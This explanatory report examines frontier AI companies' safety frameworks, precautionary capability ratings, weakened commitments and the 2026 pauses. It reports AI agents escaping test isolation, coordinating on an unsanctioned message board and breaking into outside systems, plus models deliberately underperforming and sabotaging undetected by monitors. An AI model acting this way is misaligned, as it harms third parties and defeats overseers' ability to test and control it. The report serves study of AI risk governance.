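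OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found and combined unknown flaws in both. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

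If OpenAI had waited for this conclusion before acting, its staff would have worked with Astra for another 25 days under weaker controls. The final classification still required judgement, because one condition refers to "many" critical systems and the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system.

### When protection pays

A developer can sensibly protect against a disaster that it thinks very unlikely, as the weather forecasters' rule for precautions shows. Adopting safeguards is therefore not necessarily "an implicit admission that the risks are real, imminent, and demand action", which is how Newman and colleagues, who work on AI policy at the University of California, Berkeley, interpret the safeguards of 2025.

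Let p be the probability that an unprotected model contributes to a disaster, L the loss from that disaster and C the cost of the safeguards. Without safeguards, the expected loss is p × L. With safeguards that remove the whole loss, the developer pays C and nothing else. Protection is therefore cheaper on average if:

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

If the safeguards cost $50 million and the disaster would cost $10 billion, C / L is 0.005, so protection pays when the probability is above 0.5%. At a probability of 2%, the company would spend $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $200 million. At 0.2%, the expected loss would be $20 million, less than the cost of the safeguards.

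If the safeguards prevented only half of the loss, the break-even probability would double to 1%.

Safeguards can be expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. That would be $50 million for a company that spent $250 million on computing for a model. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. If the delays let criminals do another $30 million of damage, the total cost would be $80 million and the break-even probability would be 0.8%.

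When a developer says that it "cannot rule out" a capability, it is referring to a different probability, q, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose that an unprotected model past the threshold would have a 5% chance of contributing to the disaster, and that a less capable model would have practically none. Then p = q × 5%, and protection is worthwhile once q is above 10%. Managers who are 80% sure that their model is below the threshold should still protect it, because the remaining 20% gives a p of 1%, twice the break-even figure.

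But if a model past the threshold had only a 0.4% chance of contributing to the disaster, these safeguards would not be worth $50 million even if the managers were certain that the model had crossed it. Nobody can strictly rule out anything with a probability above zero, so a developer who took "ruling out" literally would have to protect every model against every possible harm.

A precautionary classification is therefore not a probability estimate. If the developer followed the rule with these values for C and L, an outsider could infer that it put p above 0.5%, but not whether it believed 0.6% or 60%. The developers in the table did not publish their figures for p, C and L, so readers cannot infer even that lower bound.

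The break-even probability can also change while the danger stays the same. Once a company has built a filter, it might be able to apply it to the next model for $5 million, which would lower the break-even probability to 0.05%. It could then reasonably classify a model with a p of 0.1% as High, although it would have been right to leave the same model unprotected a year earlier. A run of High ratings may therefore be partly due to cheaper safeguards.

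For the same reason, a precautionary classification does not itself overstate the risk, but readers overstate it if they take "we could not rule it out" to mean "we found it". They can also understate the risk of a model rated below High, because the developer may have doubts about that model too.

### Safety cases for AI models

After classifying a model, a developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, criticised OpenAI for not saying how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked, and for not yet deciding what it would do about a model classified as Critical.

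Developers can use a safety case, like the one written for the Nimrod, to show that their safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, for example, requires a company body to approve a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level. According to Stelling and colleagues, a safety case for AI can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that the developer's controls would prevent the harm even if the model were able to cause it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

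OpenAI could no longer use the first argument for Astra once it had rated the model Critical. Its published reasons for releasing Astra match the other two arguments. OpenAI expected harm to come either from malicious users or from Astra acting without permission, and needed protection against both.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but malicious users can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore uses other safeguards too, including separate filters that look for misuse. If a filter missed 5% of harmful requests, about 0.4% would get past both the filter and the model if their mistakes were unrelated, but the full 5% would get through if every trick that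 fooled the filter also fooled the model.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would act without permission by giving it very hard hacking tasks and leaving surrounding security systems within reach as decoys. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a later clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that passing such tests without failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

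OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning, which the monitors check for signs of trouble, reveals less than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on capability tests without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules overall, but a model that can hide its abilities makes capability tests less reliable and monitors less effective.

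Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a safety case can't replace a risk model. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough, whereas a risk model is meant to identify all the ways the system could cause harm and estimate how likely and how severe each would be. They recommend building the risk model first and using it as evidence in the safety case. Otherwise, a developer could write a convincing argument about jailbreaks and leave out theft by an employee.

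### How outside reviewers scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table's last row gives the score of an imaginary company that matched the best framework on each criterion.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks |
|---|---|---|---|
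| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Best practices combined | 54% | 47% | 39% |

Meta (41%) and xAI (31%) scored highest on risk modelling because both published concrete scenarios or causal steps. The other companies scored between 4% and 29%. None published probabilities or severity scores for its scenarios, and none committed to using testers' findings to improve its risk models. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that doesn't state a limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders then have difficulty judging it. Under the cost-loss rule, such a company has chosen a break-even probability but not disclosed it.

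The scores measure the quality of companies' documents rather than how safe the companies are. A careful company that publishes little would do badly, and a company could score well for having thresholds even if they were far too high. The results also depend on what reviewers choose to count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the AI Lab Watch project, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework, and G42 came third overall with 24%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

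The reviewers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the criteria describe an ideal taken from industries with decades of practice. This is a fair reason for companies to score below 100%, but it doesn't explain why the median company scores a third of what it could by copying its competitors.

Touzet and colleagues, like Murray and colleagues, complain that developers mostly measure capabilities, which are only one input to a risk model. Touzet and colleagues add that published scenarios usually cover a single field, such as hacking, and end before the final harm. They also say that published estimates often ignore how one step affects the probability of another.

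They also compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, which all combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees, because a model's inner workings come from training, not from a design that engineers can check part by part. In one arrangement that Touzet and colleagues suggest, developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with a limit set in advance.

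*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds weaknesses even earlier in the process. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and the methods for listing them are immature. The task is unusually hard for AI because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. The paper distinguishes three kinds of problem: those that lack scientific consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where the right method is known but companies don't apply it. More research would help with the first kind but not the third. The paper deliberately leaves the solutions to others.

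These three papers agree on a good deal, but they are not independent. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI is an author of all of them.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman and colleagues make a harsher criticism in an essay reviewing five frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025. The essay represents their own views, not necessarily MIRI's. They argue that a framework should lead to an estimate of the total risk to society, and to a halt if that risk exceeds the benefits. Instead, they say, the developers listed the dangers they could foresee and prepared for those, as if the rest were small enough to ignore.

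A developer can fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, fail to detect it or fail to protect against it. Even moderate chances of each failure add up. If the chances were 10%, 10% and 20%, and each applied only when the earlier steps had succeeded, the developer would have about a 65% chance of getting all three right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8).

Collman and colleagues are particularly critical of how developers interpret tests. A test gives a lower bound on a model's abilities, since someone may later find a way to make the model do more, but the frameworks tend to treat the result as the model's true level. The paper shows this by adding the missing words to quotations. Where Google DeepMind describes protections for models that "pose risks of severe harm", it adds that these are only the models the company has assessed as posing such risks, so a dangerous model that passed the tests would not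 get the protections.

Precautionary classification partly answers this objection, because a developer that protects a model it isn't sure about has allowed for the possibility that its tests missed something. But it works only if the tests raise some doubt, and a model that hid its abilities completely would produce reassuring results. OpenAI found that Astra can underperform undetected when told to, which makes this concern more credible than it was when Collman and colleagues wrote.

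Collman and colleagues also ask developers to publish numerical risk estimates, including one for dangers nobody has thought of. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has since introduced Risk Reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review of these reports. This is much closer to what Collman and colleagues wanted than the version they reviewed. An estimate for unimagined dangers would still be a guess, as it was for the analysts in Carpenter and colleagues' model, but Collman and colleagues would rather have the guess because other people could then challenge it.

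### Risks outside the chosen categories

Companies set thresholds only for the dangers they have decided to track. Most of the twelve frameworks cover two to four areas, usually chosen from hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Stelling and colleagues scored every company between 0% and 10% on looking for new kinds of risk.

Persuasion is the best-documented case of a developer dropping a risk from its list. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, which its author, Maynard, rewrote from a draft by Anthropic's Fable 5 model, traces the category's history at OpenAI. In December 2023, persuasion was one of OpenAI's four tracked categories, with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed it in April 2025. In May 2026, a similar category, harmful manipulation, appeared in a separate OpenAI document written to meet new legal requirements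 in California and the European Union. Maynard finds little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime and concludes that regulators had begun to influence the list.

He thinks companies tend to keep risks that are severe, measurable and easy to audit, and that don't put them at too much of a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Harms that build up gradually, like the fake images in Gomez and colleagues' exercise, can easily fall below that threshold.

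OpenAI replied that persuasion did not fit the criteria of a framework for severe harms and that it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced. He pointed out that OpenAI had earlier defined the Critical level for persuasion as a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, and argued that such a model could surely cause severe harm.

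Other developers have said that they don't yet understand some risks well enough to set thresholds. Anthropic gave this reason for leaving persuasion out of the commitments that Collman and colleagues reviewed. Cohere, which makes AI for businesses, left out the risks of models acting autonomously or copying themselves because it thought the research methods were immature. Poor evidence is a good reason not to set an exact threshold, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Google DeepMind does include harmful manipulation, so a company can evidently track that risk before researchers agree on how to measure it.

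OpenAI's reply is stronger for ordinary persuasion than for extreme persuasion. A threshold works best when one new ability could suddenly make a disaster possible. A developer can deal with a steady flow of scams or propaganda better by monitoring for misuse than by delaying a release. But a high severity minimum can also exclude harms that would justify expensive safeguards. If AI-assisted fraud cost five million people $2,000 each, the total would be $10 billion, far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. By the cost-loss rule, a $50 million safeguard that prevented this fraud would still be worthwhile if the fraud's probability were above 0.5%.

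## Whether pre-committed safeguards held under pressure

Any developer can edit its own frontier safety framework, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks. A promise to add safeguards or stop work therefore holds only if the company leaves it unchanged when keeping it becomes expensive. Since 2025, companies have kept some of these promises and rewritten others. In 2026 they also paused work several times, mostly after something had gone wrong.

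### The case for deciding early

Karnofsky argued in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment that if-then commitments would help people who disagree about the danger to agree on a response. He argued that companies would also try out rules that regulators could later adopt, and developers would know which safeguards they needed and by when.

A promise to delay a release is also easier to make before anyone has to pay for it. Suppose that in January the invented company sees a 10% chance that its next model will be able to take over a corporate network, and that delaying the release to build better safeguards would cost $50 million. The expected cost of promising to delay if the model has this ability is then $5 million. By June, tests have shown that it does, customers have signed contracts, and the delay will cost the full $50 million. The expected harm from releasing the model without better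 safeguards has also risen tenfold, so managers who weighed cost against harm consistently would make the same decision in both months. The promise is meant for managers who would decide differently in June, because the cost would then come out of their own budget while most of the harm would fall on strangers.

Something still has to hold managers to their safety commitments. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that AI companies would discard safety policies that became inconvenient, because the investors and computing firms that pay for training would not tolerate promises that cut their returns. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes in AI companies' policies, cites this prediction in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and thinks later events support it.

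### Exceptions for competitors

OpenAI wrote an exception into its framework in April 2025. It said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It said it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

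Other companies have similar clauses, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the British research centre GovAI. The reasoning is that weaker safeguards add little danger if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere.

The invented company's ransomware figures show when this reasoning works. Its model would add $20 million a year to losses. A filter that prevents 90% of that increase, or $18 million, is clearly worth having if it costs $5 million. But if a rival releases an equally capable model with no filter, and three quarters of the criminals the company blocks switch to it, the filter prevents only $4.5 million of harm, which is less than it costs.

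But if both companies had filters, they would prevent the full $18 million for a combined $10 million. Each filter is worth its cost if the other company has one too. An exception for competitors is then reasonable, provided neither company uses the other's lapse as an excuse and both restore their filters together.

That calculation counts harm to the public as if the companies had to pay for it. If they pay for almost none of it, each saves $5 million by dropping its filter, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *How to stop the AI-pocalypse* (2026), an opinion article in The Jakarta Post, gives it as the reason restraint by individual companies may fail. An exception for competitors makes the problem worse, because it permits a step that each company already had a financial reason to take.

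### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause if a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

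Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave competition as the reason, telling TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while its competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports. This argument has some force. If a careful developer stops and less careful ones continue, the world may get the same capabilities a few months later with worse safeguards. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and a promise that applies only when no competitor is close behind would rarely apply to a leading AI company.

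Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

His account matters for the estimates as well as the safeguards. A company has a reason not to make a finding that would trigger an expensive promise, so a pledge meant to prevent complacency about protection can make the company complacent in its assessment. European bank supervisors had a similar incentive in 2010, when a harsher test would have failed banks that they wanted to declare sound.

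Dropping the pledge removes both the pressure and the protection. Anthropic could instead have kept the pledge and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would have addressed Karnofsky's concern but not Kaplan's.

Commitments sometimes held under pressure, as the precautionary classifications of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent show. In both cases, however, the safeguards were available and the company could release the model with them. These cases show that developers will accept some extra cost and inconvenience, but they are little evidence of whether a developer would hold back a finished model for months because the safeguards did not exist.

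### The claim about nine of twelve companies

Nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition increased, according to a picture caption in *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion piece by Nicolas Miailhe in The Business Times (September 2026). The caption gives no source. Miailhe also published the piece in Croatian as *Ako je šansa 1:5 da će nas AI uništiti* (2026).

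The claim has two likely origins, and neither supports it as worded. One is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the Seoul summit and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions. In nine of the pairs, most of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. But these nine revisions came from fewer than nine companies, since xAI made three of them. The changes also concern every kind of commitment, not just thresholds.

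Only seven of the twelve companies had published more than one labelled version, so comparing versions could hardly show that nine had moved their thresholds. Companies sometimes replaced a file without changing its label, but Zhu found only two material changes made this way.

The other candidate is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Its reviewers accused companies of moving the goalposts, a phrase the caption also uses. They graded nine companies and found that four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Someone could have combined the nine companies in the index with the twelve that have frameworks, but this is unconfirmed.

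The figure of four companies is better supported, but it comes from a critic. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. The changes are in published documents, so readers can check them without relying on the grades.

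Across all twelve pairs in Zhu's study, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to about 48% if the 173 new commitments are included, so companies were adding promises as well as loosening them. The count gives every commitment equal weight, whether it is a pledge to pause or a detail about testing.

Some of the weakenings made a promise harder to check. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerated AI research compared with 2020–2024, and gave a doubling as an example. Google's announcement of the later version said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the new threshold refers only to acceleration "from historical rates". Without a figure, testers can't tell exactly when an acceleration becomes substantial.

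Companies published explanations for eight of the revisions. For 64% of the changes in those revisions, Zhu found that someone who read only the explanation would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. In about half of these cases, the company had at least mentioned the general type of commitment. Weakenings went unidentified more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

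The main change in version 3.0 loosened commitments Anthropic had made on its own, and Anthropic explained this at length. But it did not publish a marked-up copy of this revision, the largest, though it had done so for five others. Readers could not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes from its explanation. For instance, Anthropic didn't mention that it had removed a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

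These figures depend on many judgements about wording. Zhu wrote the rules for classifying changes and settled the disputed cases, and only language models checked the classifications independently. When two other models classified a sample, the percentages moved by several points but the overall pattern stayed the same. Zhu does not conclude that anyone meant to hide anything, since staff who write an announcement may just be keener to describe what they have added.

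### Disputes over what a promise required

A company can also leave its promise as written and interpret it narrowly. Gallagher describes three such disputes.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity in February 2026. Critics, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, said that the company's framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against its users' wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It also said that it had no robust way to measure that ability. On OpenAI's reading, a model might therefore meet the condition for the safeguards without anyone finding out.

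Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. That same month it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said the update ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said it had also done further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that the update had been running on the new model. The timing suggests this but doesn't prove it.

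xAI had the clearest rule and broke it fastest, at least on a plain reading. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%. xAI's reason was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. That may reflect a real improvement, or xAI may have worked on the model until it just passed, and a single score can't distinguish the two.

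No outside body had the power to settle any of these disputes before the models came out. Stelling and colleagues also complain that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. The xAI case suggests that even a precise number isn't enough if the company also decides which models the number applies to.

### The breaches of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Both companies had already published frameworks that covered hacking, so these incidents are a good test of whether the frameworks had made the companies careful enough.

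The larger attack hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one still in internal testing, according to The New Indian Express.

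OpenAI's test was supposed to keep the agents separate from one another and the test separate from other people's computers, but both kinds of isolation failed. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

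The first kind of isolation greatly affects an estimate of severity. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each of 1,200 separate agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to break into an outside system. There is about a 70% chance that at least one will try, but the average number that try is only 1.2. If the agents can share what they find, one agent's attempt can lead all the others to try. An analyst who assumed that the agents worked alone could have correctly estimated the likelihood of an attack but greatly underestimated its size.

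Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that misconfigured evaluations dating back to April had let Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model break into three organisations. Malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, at least three months after the first of these evaluations. In early August, Meta reported that a model had similarly got round another company's security. Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. Australia said the same month that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to The Indian Express's *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* (2026).

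Several published scenarios resembled parts of these events. Meta's framework already described a model that breaks into a large company's network without human help, although that model then demands a ransom. Mengesha and colleagues' questions about cyber crises allow for an unintended attack by an AI system acting without approval, which closely fits the Hugging Face breach. However, their scenarios were for national emergencies, and the breach was much smaller.

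In July the harm began inside the tests, a starting point that the threat scenarios behind the frameworks mostly lacked. In those scenarios, harm usually begins when a criminal gets hold of a model or when a model escapes from its developer, and testing is one of the protections. A reader of a framework that listed hacking as a tracked risk might reasonably have thought that the company had prepared for this danger, much as the people who saw a shortened fault tree gave too little weight to its missing branches.

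According to The New Indian Express, some observers noted that people had switched off some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Testers have good reason to do this in a capability test, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But isolation then has to prevent harm that refusals and filters would normally help prevent, so a test needs stronger isolation than an ordinary product does.

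OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity since February, and the Future of Life Institute's July index described how Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Both companies had ample evidence that one of their agents could break into a real system if it could reach one, and their protection was weaker than that evidence justified. In the same index, the institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before broad internal use. Axios reported on the index four days before the attack began.

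OpenAI is harder to blame for failing to predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate. Anthropic had not yet disclosed its own breaches, and those did not involve a swarm on this scale. An estimate that left out cooperation would have been wrong but perhaps not unreasonable in June, whereas it would have been unreasonable from August onwards.

### Promised and improvised pauses

Both companies then held back some of their work. The table lists the main steps and how closely each followed an earlier promise.

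| Announced or reported in 2026 | What the company did | What came before it | Promised in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet tighter controls | It could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level | Largely |
| 18 August | OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face breach and the doubts about Astra | Partly |
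| 31 August | Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | The breaches during its tests | Apparently not |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Further incidents involving its agents | Apparently not |
| 28 September | OpenAI reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Unclear |

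The 7 August pause is the best example of a pre-committed safeguard that worked, because OpenAI's framework already required protection while a Critical model was in development.

The training pause announced on 18 August was only partly the result of a pre-committed safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, aimed at preparing models for release. The largest planned run restarted on 28 August. Doubts about Astra gave OpenAI a reason under its framework to delay such work, but the company was also responding to a breach that had already happened. It began rewriting its safety rules soon afterwards, which suggests that the old rules did not fully specify how to respond.

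*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic stopped some work even though the company had dropped its general pledge to pause six months earlier. A company can evidently show restraint without having promised it. But these measures lasted weeks and applied to particular tests and training environments. The old pledge could have stopped a model's development for as long as its safeguards were inadequate, which would have cost the company far more.

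News agencies gave different accounts of why OpenAI paused training in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) linked the pause to an incident on 20 September, in which an agent got past restrictions on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) linked it to incidents over the summer. In both accounts, the pause was a response to something that had gone wrong. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It made this promise after the event and will judge for itself whether it has met the condition.

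The shelved release may be the most encouraging of the five steps, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch over harm the model might do to customers rather than harm it had already done. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. However, the decision followed months of embarrassing incidents, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done with the same test results a year earlier.

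Improvised restraint can respond to problems that nobody foresaw. No set of promises written in 2025 would have mentioned a message board shared by 1,200 agents. But nobody outside the company can plan around this kind of restraint. Customers, competitors and governments could not have known in June that a breach would lead to a two-week pause, and they don't know how the company will respond to the next one.

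On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers across the industry should slow down when safeguards can't keep pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023 because models then were too weak to do much harm as agents.

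Coordination would answer Kaplan's objection, but it needs the details an if-then commitment normally specifies. When the Future of Life Institute reviewed the companies' earlier statements in favour of a possible pause, it found that all of them depended on competitors in several countries stopping at the same time. The companies had not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

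### The limits of self-reported conduct

Almost all the evidence about these pauses comes from the companies that announced them. An outsider can see that a company did not release a product, but not whether a training run really stopped, how much other work continued or whether the company had another reason to stop. For example, engineers repairing a breached test system may have to interrupt training anyway.

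Announcements also can't show how often companies failed to act. A developer that finds and reports three breaches looks worse than one that never checked its records.

Missing reports are common. In October 2026, The Indian Express reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis had studied 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Only 31 had published safety-test results that could be matched to the model, and only nine had them by launch. The developers may have run other tests privately, so the study measures disclosure rather than safety. The study gave no comparable figure for American companies.

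New laws help a little. Zhu explains that California requires large developers to publish a changed framework within 30 days and justify the changes, while the European Union's code of practice asks for a log of how and why the framework changed. Zhu recommends a list of every weakened commitment, which neither requires. California's fines are also small. Gallagher notes that the maximum is $1 million per violation and puts Anthropic's annual revenue early in 2026 at nearly $20 billion. At that rate, the company would earn $1 million in less than half an hour, so a fine alone would hardly persuade it to accept a delay of several weeks.

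Outside evaluators with regular access could check more than readers of a published document can. In September, Anthropic committed to giving them offices, access badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Olson writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026) that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it, and outside access could address some of that distrust. An evaluator with a badge could find out whether a paused training run had restarted early, but the public would learn of it only if the evaluator were free to publish without the company's permission.

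## Worst-case estimates compared with later results

Researchers outside the AI companies have since measured several things that people had warned about or tried to predict. Most of these measurements concern capability rather than harm, and a forecaster who correctly predicts a model's abilities can still be badly wrong about the harm it causes.

### The staged release of GPT-2

Early in 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing English for its time. It came in four sizes, and OpenAI at first released only the smallest. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI was concerned that people would misuse the larger versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explained that a staged release left time between versions to analyse the risks and benefits.

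OpenAI released the largest version that November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI laboratory that had released a model in stages, praised the intention but told MIT Technology Review that he doubted "all the fanfare was warranted".

The publicity may have been excessive, but nobody can measure how accurate the warning was, because OpenAI never said how likely misuse was or how much damage it would do. The nine months without strong evidence of misuse were also a weak test, since the largest version was not yet public.

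Misuse of this kind is also hard to detect. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of text from the largest version of GPT-2. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and GPT-2 had written 100 out of every 100,000 online reviews. The detector would flag 95 of those 100, along with 4,995 genuine reviews, so fewer than 2% of the flagged reviews would be fake. OpenAI thought the detector was not accurate enough to use alone.

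There was stronger evidence that people could misuse GPT-2 than that they had done so. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute adapted it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a Cornell survey, people gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. A staged release makes this kind of comparison possible, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the largest version.

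If the delay did little harm, even a small chance of mass-produced fraud could have justified it under the cost-loss rule. But the delay may not have prevented much, because other developers had released larger language models since August and OpenAI accepted that determined people could build their own.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave a different justification. He said AI researchers would need examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one. The release was therefore partly a rehearsal, which OpenAI could carry out without predicting that harm would occur.

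### RAND's planning exercise

By 2023, people were worried that chatbots could help terrorists plan biological attacks. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how RAND tested this. Twelve teams of three people played attackers in four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and the other two also had a language model from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

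Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for its biology and for its operations. The researchers then multiplied the two scores and took the square root, which penalises a plan with one very weak part. A team that scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations got 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

None of the teams' plans was good enough for an effective attack. Plans written with a language model averaged 3.30, and plans written without one averaged 3.52. This difference could easily be due to chance, but with only 12 teams, the study could not rule out a fairly large benefit from AI. The published statistics imply a 95% interval for the effect of AI from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better.

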